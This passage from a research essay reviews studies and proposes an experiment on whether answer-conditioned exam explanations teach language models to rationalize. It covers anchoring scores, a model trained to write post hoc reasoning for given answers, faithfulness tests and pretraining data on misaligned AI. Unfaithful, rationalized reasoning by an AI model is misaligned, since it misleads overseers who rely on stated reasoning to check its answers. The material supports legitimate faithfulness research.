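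Seeing the answer doesn't have to distort the reasoning. If Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning, then by Bayes' rule

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

A writer who saw the answer and followed this rule perfectly would produce the same mix of reasoning as someone who tried the question many times without the answer and kept only the attempts that ended in A. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are sound and reach the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 70% are vague and reach it 40% of the time. About half of the successful attempts would then be sound, as would about half of the perfect writer's explanations.

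Real models only approximate this rule. The approximation is probably worst when P(A | Q) is small, because the model then has few sound ways to reason to the answer, and STaR reveals the answer for those questions. But withholding the answer can also cause problems. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts instead of revealing the answer, more attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which made the resulting models worse.

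### Filling in explanations for web questions

Yue and colleagues applied the practice to the question-answer pairs they had extracted from the web. They used two language models to clean up the text and to add the steps leading to the given answer where a pair had no explanation. They then fine-tuned several base models on the resulting 10 million pairs. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K. Its average over seven benchmarks rose by 14 points.

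These results date from 2024, when base models were much weaker. The added explanations also can't account for all of the improvement, because the two language models removed irrelevant text and fixed the formatting, and any training on questions and answers would have taught a base model something about responding to questions. Yue and colleagues report no separate result for pairs with added explanations. People who checked 50 of the rewritten pairs found that 78% had improved and 10% contained errors that the language models had introduced.

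The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on pairs from educational sites and, separately, on pairs from forums. The educational pairs led to higher accuracy on GSM8K (58.0% against 51.0%) and slightly higher accuracy on MATH (24.8% against 24.0%), while the forum pairs led to slightly higher accuracy on the science and technology questions in MMLU. This roughly compares text whose writers often had the answer key with text whose writers usually didn't. The results give no sign that exam-style text harms accuracy, although language models had rewritten both sets.

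*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes reasoning from questions and their answers, and a second model is trained on it. The method keeps a piece of reasoning only if the second model gives the correct answer after reading it. This filter removes reasoning that points to a different answer, but an explanation that simply reveals the answer would pass.

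*TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong model's answers and reconstructs reasoning for them in the style of the model that will learn from it. It uses a critic trained to distinguish genuine from reconstructed reasoning. If developers select text that such a critic misclassifies as genuine, the result may be harder to recognize as written from the answer, whether or not it is more faithful. *TraceForge* also describes an earlier method, Trace Inversion, whose reconstructed reasoning was better training data than answers alone and sometimes better than the original reasoning, though it was less effective for coding. Knowing the answer in advance therefore doesn't always make reasoning less useful for training.

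### Measuring the answer's influence on the text

Peng and colleagues tried to measure how much a visible answer shapes the reasoning, using three scores they call lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

Suppose a user asks for a word to describe a report that even specialists have to read several times, and the reference answer is "Abstruse or obscure".

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

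lexical = Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) / Σ idf(w) × (count of w in A).

The sums run over the answer's content words that aren't already in the question, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight. If the sums cover *abstruse* (weight 6) and *obscure* (weight 4), reasoning that mentions only *obscure* scores 4/10, or 0.4.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict for a model that can see the answer:

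trajectory = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the reasoning has reached "The writing must be". Without the answer, a model might give four next words a probability of 1/4 each, which is an entropy of 2 bits. With the answer, it might give only two words a probability of 1/2 each, which is 1 bit, so the difference at this point is 1 bit. To save computation, the researchers measured this difference at only five points in each piece of reasoning.

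Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer:

probabilistic = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q), limited to values from 0 to 1.

Here ℓ is the average base-2 log probability of the answer's tokens. If ℓ is −4 before the model receives the reasoning and −1 afterwards, the score is 0.75.

None of these scores directly measures rationalizing. Any correct derivation of the 24° angle in the SAT triangle problem makes that answer nearly certain, so it gets a high probabilistic score whether or not it is a rationalization. A high trajectory score can be harmless when a question has many good answers. If someone asks for a name for their cat and the reference answer is Pickle, seeing the answer makes the reasoning much easier to predict, but choosing Pickle isn't deceptive. The questions in this study came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots,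 and many were probably open-ended like this one.

The researchers gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, questions with their answers and compared several ways of prompting it for the reasoning. The plain prompt asked for the solution and then an explanation, the same order many prep pages use. A second prompt told the model not to hint at the solution in its explanation. A third had the model write an abstract plan before the reasoning, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".

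The next table shows the trajectory scores multiplied by 100. On this scale, 0 corresponds to reasoning written without the answer, and 50 to the middle of the methods compared.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 | 0 |
| From the answer, plain prompt | 31.5 | 47.5 |
| From the answer, told to hide it | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| From the answer, plan first | 22.8 | 33.3 |

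Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in its reasoning, but made the reasoning more dependent on the answer by this measure. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think about a white bear think about it more. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

This result is less certain than the paper's abstract implies. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B instead, the rescaled score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of their measure also seemed to show an increase, but they replaced it after a rerun with a proper baseline showed that the effect was no longer robust. They also asked two language models to rate how much the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. One rated the hidden-answer version slightly worse than the plain one, and the other slightly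 better.

Hiding the answer probably does little to reduce its influence. This matters for exam pages because a writer can save the answer for the last line and still have it in mind throughout. Writing a plan first lowered the trajectory score with both models, but the raw score of 22.8 is still about ten times the score for reasoning written without the answer.

### The fall in competition maths scores

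Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on this kind of reasoning. They had Qwen3-Max answer 100,000 LMArena questions and a version of Qwen3-235B write the reasoning from those answers. They then tested the models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for high-school students, and on the hardest part of the science benchmark GPQA.

| Reasoning used for training | AIME, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-32B | GPQA, Qwen3-8B | GPQA, Qwen3-32B |
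|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Plain prompt | 33.3% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 60.6% |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
| Plan first | 40.0% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 62.7% |
| Plan first, specially trained writer | 44.2% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 65.2% |

Training on plain answer-conditioned reasoning cut the number of AIME problems Qwen3-8B solved from 21 to 10. The researchers blame the confident, direct style of such reasoning, which they say fails when a model has to find the answer itself.

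They also acknowledge that the training questions contained little mathematics comparable to AIME. Fine-tuning a strong reasoning model on ordinary chat questions could weaken its mathematics even if nobody had seen the answers in advance. Every trained version of Qwen3-8B, including the best, lost at least 25 points, so much of the loss may come from something they all shared.

The length of the reasoning could be one such factor. In the anchoring tests, the plain explanations averaged about 380 tokens, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on a competition problem. Peng and colleagues don't report the length of the training examples, but if the examples were similarly short, the models may have learned to stop reasoning too early.

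For AIME, neither the main text nor the appendices report results for a model trained on reasoning about the same questions written without the answers. The paper makes this comparison only on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with 16,000 training questions. There, forward reasoning scored 45.2 and plain answer-conditioned reasoning scored 44.0. With Kimi 2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These gaps of 1.2 and 2.4 points are much smaller than the 37-point fall on AIME.

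Comparing the trained models with each other is more informative, because a shared lack of mathematics can't explain the differences between them. Planning first instead of using the plain prompt gained Qwen3-8B two AIME problems but gained Qwen3-32B none. Telling the writer to hide the answer hurt the larger model but not the smaller one. These results only weakly support the idea that more anchoring causes more harm. The anchoring scores in the previous table also come from explanations by Qwen3-4B, so they don't describe the actual training examples.

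The last row in the table is hard to interpret for another reason. According to the training formula, the student received the answer along with the question. If so, the best results came from a model trained only with the answer provided, which conflicts with the researchers' explanation, though the formula may just contain a notation error. The model that wrote the student's training reasoning had also learned from examples based on reasoning by the stronger Qwen3-Max, so answer dependence wasn't the only thing that changed.

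*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) examines a similar loss of performance in a model that regenerates its solution with a correct one in view and is then trained on it. The paper attributes the decline to the loss of expressions of uncertainty. When the prompt asked for a full solution that included uncertainty, the responses were about 65% longer and recovered part of the missing behaviour. This fits Peng and colleagues' explanation, although shorter reasoning and less uncertainty are hard to separate.

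### A model trained to justify a given answer

Liu and colleagues trained a model to write post hoc reasoning so that they would have a known case to test their measures on. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples of each of three kinds of puzzle: counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, doing calculations with dates, and finding the largest island on a grid.

In one puzzle, the task is to find the smallest number of swaps that would make 10001111001110 alternate. The string has eight 1s and six 0s, so this is impossible, and the correct answer is −1. The prompt includes this answer and an instruction to write plausible reasoning that supports it. The model learns from a response that contains the reasoning followed by −1.

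The researchers used the same verified reasoning to train a healthy comparison model, whose prompts didn't include the answers. The two training sets differed only in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test what a model learns from explanations whose writers were influenced by the answer. On an exam page, the answer key may have changed what the writer wrote.

Liu and colleagues turned their no-thinking test into a score, where p₁ is the probability of the model's answer after the reasoning and p₀ is its probability without it:

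necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀).

Necessity is about 0.88 if the probability is 0.9 with reasoning and 0.2 without it, and 0 if the two probabilities are equal. As training went on, necessity fell further for the post hoc model than for the comparison model on all three kinds of puzzle.

However, the prompt in this test contained the correct answer even when the researchers told the model not to reason. The model could get a low score just by copying the answer, as GPT-J learned to do when Zelikman and colleagues left the marks in its training data. The test shows that the measure detects a model that doesn't need its reasoning, but the researchers didn't test whether the habit carried over to prompts without an answer. The claim about exam explanations requires that it does.

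A test with wrong answers in the prompt would also have been useful. All the answers in the training prompts were correct, so sound reasoning could always support them. The model may have learned to rely on a stated answer without learning to invent reasons for a wrong one.

### Exam questions without explanations

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured faithfulness on ordinary questions after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense or mathematical questions. The two medical datasets consist of real exam questions from the United States and India. Only the mathematical training examples included reasoning; the rest contained just answers.

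They then asked each model to reason step by step and applied versions of the tests by Lanham and colleagues. They cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, replaced the remaining steps with dots, or paraphrased some steps to see whether the answer depended on the exact wording.

On average, faithfulness fell after fine-tuning, mainly in the smaller models, particularly after training on questions that needed little reasoning. All three models also became less accurate on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, even after training on GSM8K itself.

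Training on exam questions and answer keys might make a model's answers depend less on its reasoning, even without explanations. It rewards the model for going straight from question to answer, as does training on a prep page that prints the key first.

But the result doesn't clearly show that the models rationalized. A model that has just learned to answer medical questions directly will often give the same answer when its reasoning is cut short. Easy questions cause the same problem in these tests generally. Lobo and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama often failed to write good reasoning. If an answer doesn't depend on a few useless sentences, that doesn't show that the model invented reasons to defend it.

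*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a more extreme version of this problem, in which small reasoning models lose their explicit reasoning during fine-tuning. The researchers test whether changing how training handles missing reasoning prevents this loss, and compare that change with adding reasoning from a teacher model. Studies of faithfulness also need to check whether a model still writes out its reasoning, because a model that writes hardly any may fail a test of whether its answers depend on that reasoning, even if it isn't rationalizing.

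### Skill, style or early commitment?

Exam explanations could teach a model to justify whatever answer is in its context, to write in a direct and confident style, or to choose an answer before reasoning. The next table shows which parts of the problem each study covers.

| Study | Did the writer of the reasoning see the answer? | Was the answer in the test prompt? | What the study measured in the trained model |
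|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Yes, for questions the model got wrong | No | Accuracy |
| Yue and colleagues | Yes, where an explanation was missing | No | Accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | No | Accuracy and quality of responses |
| Liu and colleagues | Apparently not | Yes | Whether the answer needed the reasoning |
| Lobo and colleagues | Mostly no reasoning to write | No | Accuracy and faithfulness |

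No study in the table trained a model on reasoning whose writer had seen the answer and then tested the model's faithfulness on questions where it wasn't given the answer. The anchoring scores come closest, but they measure the training text, not the reasoning of models trained on it.

The results support the style route most. Reasoning written from the answer is more predictable and probably less exploratory, and models trained on it sometimes do worse on hard problems. But a bad style can make a model wrong without making it unfaithful. For example, a model that has learned to write briefly and never check its work might start the triangle problem by subtracting 132 from 180 and getting 58 instead of 48, then subtract 24 and answer 34°. The answer is wrong, but the written steps produced it. Errors like this could account for the entire drop on AIME.

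Higher accuracy isn't evidence that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. GPT-J improved on CommonsenseQA after training on explanations, some of them very weak. It may have learned facts from them, or which kind of option tends to be right, and its new reasoning could still have had no effect on its answers.

There is less evidence that models learn a general skill of justification. STaR shows that even an early model could justify an answer someone had marked, before any special training to do so. It may have learned this in pretraining, but the result doesn't show which pages it learned from. The model that answered "train station" after arguing for the airport suggests that training with visible answers can strengthen copying more than justification.

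Lobo and colleagues found some evidence of early commitment, but mostly in models trained without explanations. If that result holds in newer models, the answer key on a prep page might encourage early commitment more than the explanation next to it does.

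## What experiment would isolate the effect of exam explanations?

The best experiment would probably train copies of one base model on the same exam questions, vary only the text that accompanies the questions, and compare how often the copies rationalize. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the writer's knowledge of the answer from the effects of other features of exam explanations, such as tidiness and length. The computing time looks manageable, since by a rough calculation sixty training runs would need about a ninth of what one recent study used for a single run.

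### Six training sets

The experiment would start with a million new multiple-choice questions, so that no model could have memorized them. At the price An paid, about three cents a question, they would cost roughly $31,000. One strong language model would write all the explanations and solutions, because writers might differ in ability.

This model would first solve every question without an answer key and write down everything it tried, including dead ends. Its answer, right or wrong, would then be the key in every training set. In a separate session, the same model would receive the question with this key and write an explanation.

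The researchers should use the solver's answers as the key because the alternatives are worse. If they discarded wrong solutions, they would select text by its answer, which has some of the same effect as showing the writer the key. If they kept the wrong solutions and printed the right answers after them, they would create the kind of noisy data that taught small transformers to ignore their written steps in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* Some of the solver's answers would be wrong, probably more than in official exam material, but the same ones would be wrong in every set.

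| Training set | What accompanies each question | Tokens from exam items | Tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and key | The key | 100 million | 400 million |
| Answer-first | The key, then the explanation | 300 million | 200 million |
| Explanation-first | The same explanation, then the key | 300 million | 200 million |
| Unaided solution | The solver's full attempt, then its answer | 500 million | 0 |
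| Trimmed solution | The same attempt without its dead ends, then the answer | 300 million | 200 million |
| Unrelated text | No questions | 0 | 500 million |

These figures assume 100 tokens for a question with its options and key, 200 for an explanation or trimmed solution, and 400 for a full attempt. The filler would be web text of similar quality, matched to the questions by topic using Wettig and colleagues' labels. Repeating the questions would also equalize the totals, but the model would learn the repeated questions better.

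Before training, the researchers should check that the answer key shaped the explanations, perhaps using the trajectory score developed by Peng and colleagues. They should also score some real prep pages. If human explanations depend much less on the key than the machine-written ones do, the results may not apply to human explanations.

### What each comparison tests

The most important comparison is between the explanation-first set and the trimmed solutions. The two sets have the same questions, answers and page order, and similar length and style, but only the writer of the explanations knew the answer in advance. If such explanations teach a model to commit to an answer early, that answer should be easier to read from the model's internal state before it starts to reason.

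Comparing the answer-first set with the question-and-key set tests whether models learn a general skill of justification, because both sets print the key but only the answer-first set argues for it. The models should differ most when a prompt suggests an answer. Comparing the full and trimmed solutions tests the effect of style, because they differ only in whether they include dead ends. The editor has to keep good points in favour of rejected options, or the trimmed solutions would become one-sided in the same way as exam explanations.

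Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran a closely related experiment on the order of answers and explanations in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They had a larger model write reasons for known answers, then fine-tuned small models with the reasons before or after the answer. GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 63.1% without reasons, 67.2% with reasons before the answer and 70.9% with reasons after it. Shuffling the words of the reasons barely changed accuracy when they came after the answer (69.6%), but cut it to 34.6% when they came before.

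The answer-first models therefore seem to have learned more from the words in the reasons than from the argument. They also became confident in the answer at an earlier layer of the network, which fits early commitment. But Wadhwa and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and a model that knows more might also be confident earlier. A useful follow-up would add a set of answer-first explanations with their words shuffled. If that set increased rationalizing as much as the intact explanations did, the model wouldn't be learning it from the arguments.

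### The choice of training stage

Training from scratch gives complete control over what a model has read, but one-billion-parameter models reason too poorly for some of the tests needed here. Wettig and colleagues trained models of this size from scratch on 29 billion tokens, and their baseline scored only 30.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Xin tested five checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the box-swapping task, and none got the steps before the edit right more than 1.4% of the time.

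Continued pretraining of a larger open model is a better choice and takes less compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 H100-hours to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training that model on another billion tokens would take about 36 H100-hours, compared with about 150 for one of the small models trained from scratch.

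Olmo 3 7B at the end of pretraining would be a good starting point. Its data are public, and its developers held back their collections of question-answer pairs until midtraining, the next stage. Each copy of the model would train on one of the six sets plus the same 500 million tokens, mostly repeated from the original corpus. Tice and colleagues used the same proportions in one of their experiments and found that adding documents late in training changed base models the most.

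The disadvantage is that this model has already been trained on exam pages. At the middle estimate of 0.01%, its corpus would contain about 600 million tokens of answer-conditioned explanation, three times what the experiment would add. If adding more had no effect, that might be because the model had already learned all it could from such pages. Training a few small models from scratch, with and without the explanations, would help to rule this out, at least for the simpler tests.

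It seems better to add exam explanations to a corpus in several amounts and see whether the effect grows than to remove exam pages. Removal would test the strong claim more directly, but if explanations made up 0.01% of a corpus of 29 billion tokens, there would be only about 14,500 of them at 200 tokens each, and the effect of removing them would probably be too small to detect. The effect of adding explanations may not grow steadily, since the small transformers mentioned above changed their behaviour quite suddenly.

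### Controls from earlier data experiments

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes models misbehave. They removed such text from one model's training data, and for two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions related to the added documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
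|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding misaligned examples seemed to have an effect, but not on questions from sources that the documents didn't cover. The experiment on exam explanations should therefore leave whole subjects out of the training sets and use them for testing. Tice and colleagues also gave every model multiple-choice practice, so the models were equally familiar with the test format, and replaced the text they removed with other documents.

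The models then went through identical post-training. The model trained on extra misaligned examples had been more misaligned than the unfiltered one, but after post-training it was less misaligned. Researchers should therefore test for rationalizing both before and after post-training, and ideally try each training set with more than one post-training recipe.

An experiment that removes exam pages from the training data could replace them with forum answers on the same subjects. The choice of replacement matters because removing a broad source can harm a model in many ways. When *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one dataset at a time, removing the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu did the most damage across code, mathematics and general knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons and, in one version, replaced some of it with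 documents that had triggered the same keyword filter but that a classifier judged harmless. This kept the amount of scientific text similar.

There is also some evidence that continued pretraining can teach a reasoning habit. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) selected mathematical web pages rich in behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and trained a small Llama model on them. During reinforcement learning, the model then improved at a number puzzle as much as a Qwen model that already had these habits.

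In a separate experiment with solutions to the puzzle, Gandhi and colleagues included two controls worth copying. Meaningless placeholder text of the same length gave no benefit, so length alone didn't explain the improvement. Wrong solutions that showed the right habits worked as well as correct ones. These results concern accuracy, but they make it more plausible that models could pick up a habit of justification from web pages too.

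### Measuring rationalizing at equal accuracy

The experiment should use four outcomes, each with some adjustments:

- **Unmentioned cues.** The measure should be the share of all questions on which a model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. The share of followed cues that a model mentions would be harder to compare, because one copy may follow more cues than another.
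- **Contradictory pairs.** These would be the reversed questions from Arcuschin and colleagues. They prompted their base model with five examples written by a tuned model, which could have passed on its habits. All the copies here should get the same examples, written by the unaided solver.
- **Early answers.** Probes like those of Cox and colleagues would test whether the answer is readable before the reasoning starts.
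- **Step edits.** Xin's box task needs written steps, but the final OLMo 2 7B got the steps before the edit right only 20% of the time. If Olmo 3 is also too weak, the researchers could first teach every copy the task with the same examples.

Any test of whether a model needs its reasoning should also force it to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning when it was asked to answer directly. Reasoning seemed to improve the most accurate of their 36 models by only 2.7 points when the baseline was asking for a direct answer, but by 16.0 points when the baseline was forcing one.

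Differences in accuracy could easily be mistaken for differences in rationalizing. Suppose two models both rationalize on 10% of the questions they get wrong and 2% of those they get right. If one is 60% accurate and the other 70%, their overall rates are 5.2% and 4.4%, even though they rationalize equally often on each kind of question. Xin found a correlation of 0.99 between how accurately models wrote the steps and how often their answers followed an edited step, so differences in accuracy are a serious problem for the edited-step test too.

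The researchers should therefore compare copies on questions of similar difficulty, measured on the starting model before any of the new training. Choosing questions that each copy gets right would be less fair, because the training would affect which questions are chosen. They could also compare checkpoints at which the copies are equally accurate. Testing several checkpoints would also be useful because unfaithful reasoning can be a temporary phase of training, as in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*.

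### How many questions and training runs?

Suppose one copy is unfaithful on 3% of Arcuschin and colleagues' 4,834 question pairs and another on 2%, or about 145 pairs and 97. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 4,834] ≈ 0.0032

or 0.32 percentage points. The difference of one point is therefore about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

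However, the question pairs aren't independent. Each pair of places, films or people appears in two question pairs, such as one about which is larger and one about which is smaller. If both always gave the same result, there would be only 2,417 independent pairs, and the difference would be 2.2 standard errors. The questions also cover 29 properties with two comparisons each, which makes 58 groups of about 83 question pairs. If results within a group had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about five times as large (1 + 82 × 0.05 = 5.1), and the difference would fall to 1.4 standard errors. Testing both copies on the same questions would recover some of this precision.

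Even a very large set of questions would only show that these two particular copies differ. Models trained on the same data can differ by chance, for example because the documents were in a different order. The next table is calculated using independent question pairs and an invented standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs.

| Runs per training set | Standard error of the difference | The one-point difference in standard errors |
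|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.52 points | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 points | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.39 points | 2.6 |

Nobody knows how much rationalizing varies between training runs, and the amount of variation differs a lot among other measures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one kind of training changed average performance by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to 0.9. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty runs of small models and reports mostly consistent training, with some outliers. If an experiment trains only one copy of the model on each set, as Tice and colleagues did, a single outlier could determine the result.

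Ten runs for each of the six sets would take about 2,200 H100 hours, not counting the tests. The analysis could follow *ReScraper* (2026), which trained five models on each of two corpora and compared the average scores with a Welch t-test, treating each training run as one observation.

Runs that start from the same checkpoint probably vary less than models trained from scratch. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), repeating only the last 10% of training with different data changed average accuracy by about 0.1 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, even when they saw the data in the same order. Showing that the result is general would therefore require repeating the whole experiment with at least one other starting model.

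### Confounds and predictions

| Confound | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Topic | Use the same questions in every set that has them, match the filler by topic, and test on subjects left out of training |
| Memorized items | Write new questions and check that none of the test questions overlap with them |
| Answer format | Put some other multiple-choice questions in the shared text, balance the answer letters, and include tests that aren't multiple-choice |
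| Length | Equalize the tokens, keep explanations and trimmed solutions equally long, and report how much reasoning each copy writes |
| Factual knowledge | State the facts that the explanations use in the shared text |

A copy trained on questions and answer keys may also stop writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model fine-tuned in one pass on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning left its reasoning empty 23.6% of the time when asked to think. The researchers should count responses with empty reasoning separately from rationalizations.

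The experiment would control for factual knowledge in the same way as *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), which kept every fact available as a plain statement and varied which facts appeared in reasoning examples.

The researchers should also train one more copy of the model on examples written to defend a suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. If the tests couldn't detect rationalizing in that copy, finding no difference between the others would be weak evidence that the explanations have no effect. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, perhaps half a percentage point on the contradictory pairs.

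| Result to look for | If the strong claim is right | If only the weak claim is right | If post-training is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a suggested answer: answer-first against question and key | More unmentioned cue-following after answer-first training | Similar cue-following, but more convincing arguments for the suggested answer | No clear difference before post-training |
| Contradictory pairs: explanation-first against trimmed solutions | More contradictions after explanation-first training | Similar rates | Similar rates before post-training |
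| Answers readable before reasoning: explanation-first against trimmed solutions | Easier to read after explanation-first training, if early commitment is the route | No clear difference | No clear difference before post-training |
| Step edits at equal accuracy: explanation-first against trimmed solutions | Answers follow the edited steps less often after explanation-first training | No clear difference | No clear difference before post-training |
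| Larger amounts of explanation | More rationalizing, though perhaps not in proportion | More exam-like wording, but no more rationalizing | Little change |
| The same post-training for every copy | Differences between the training sets shrink but remain | Differences in wording may remain | Rationalizing rises by a similar amount in every copy |
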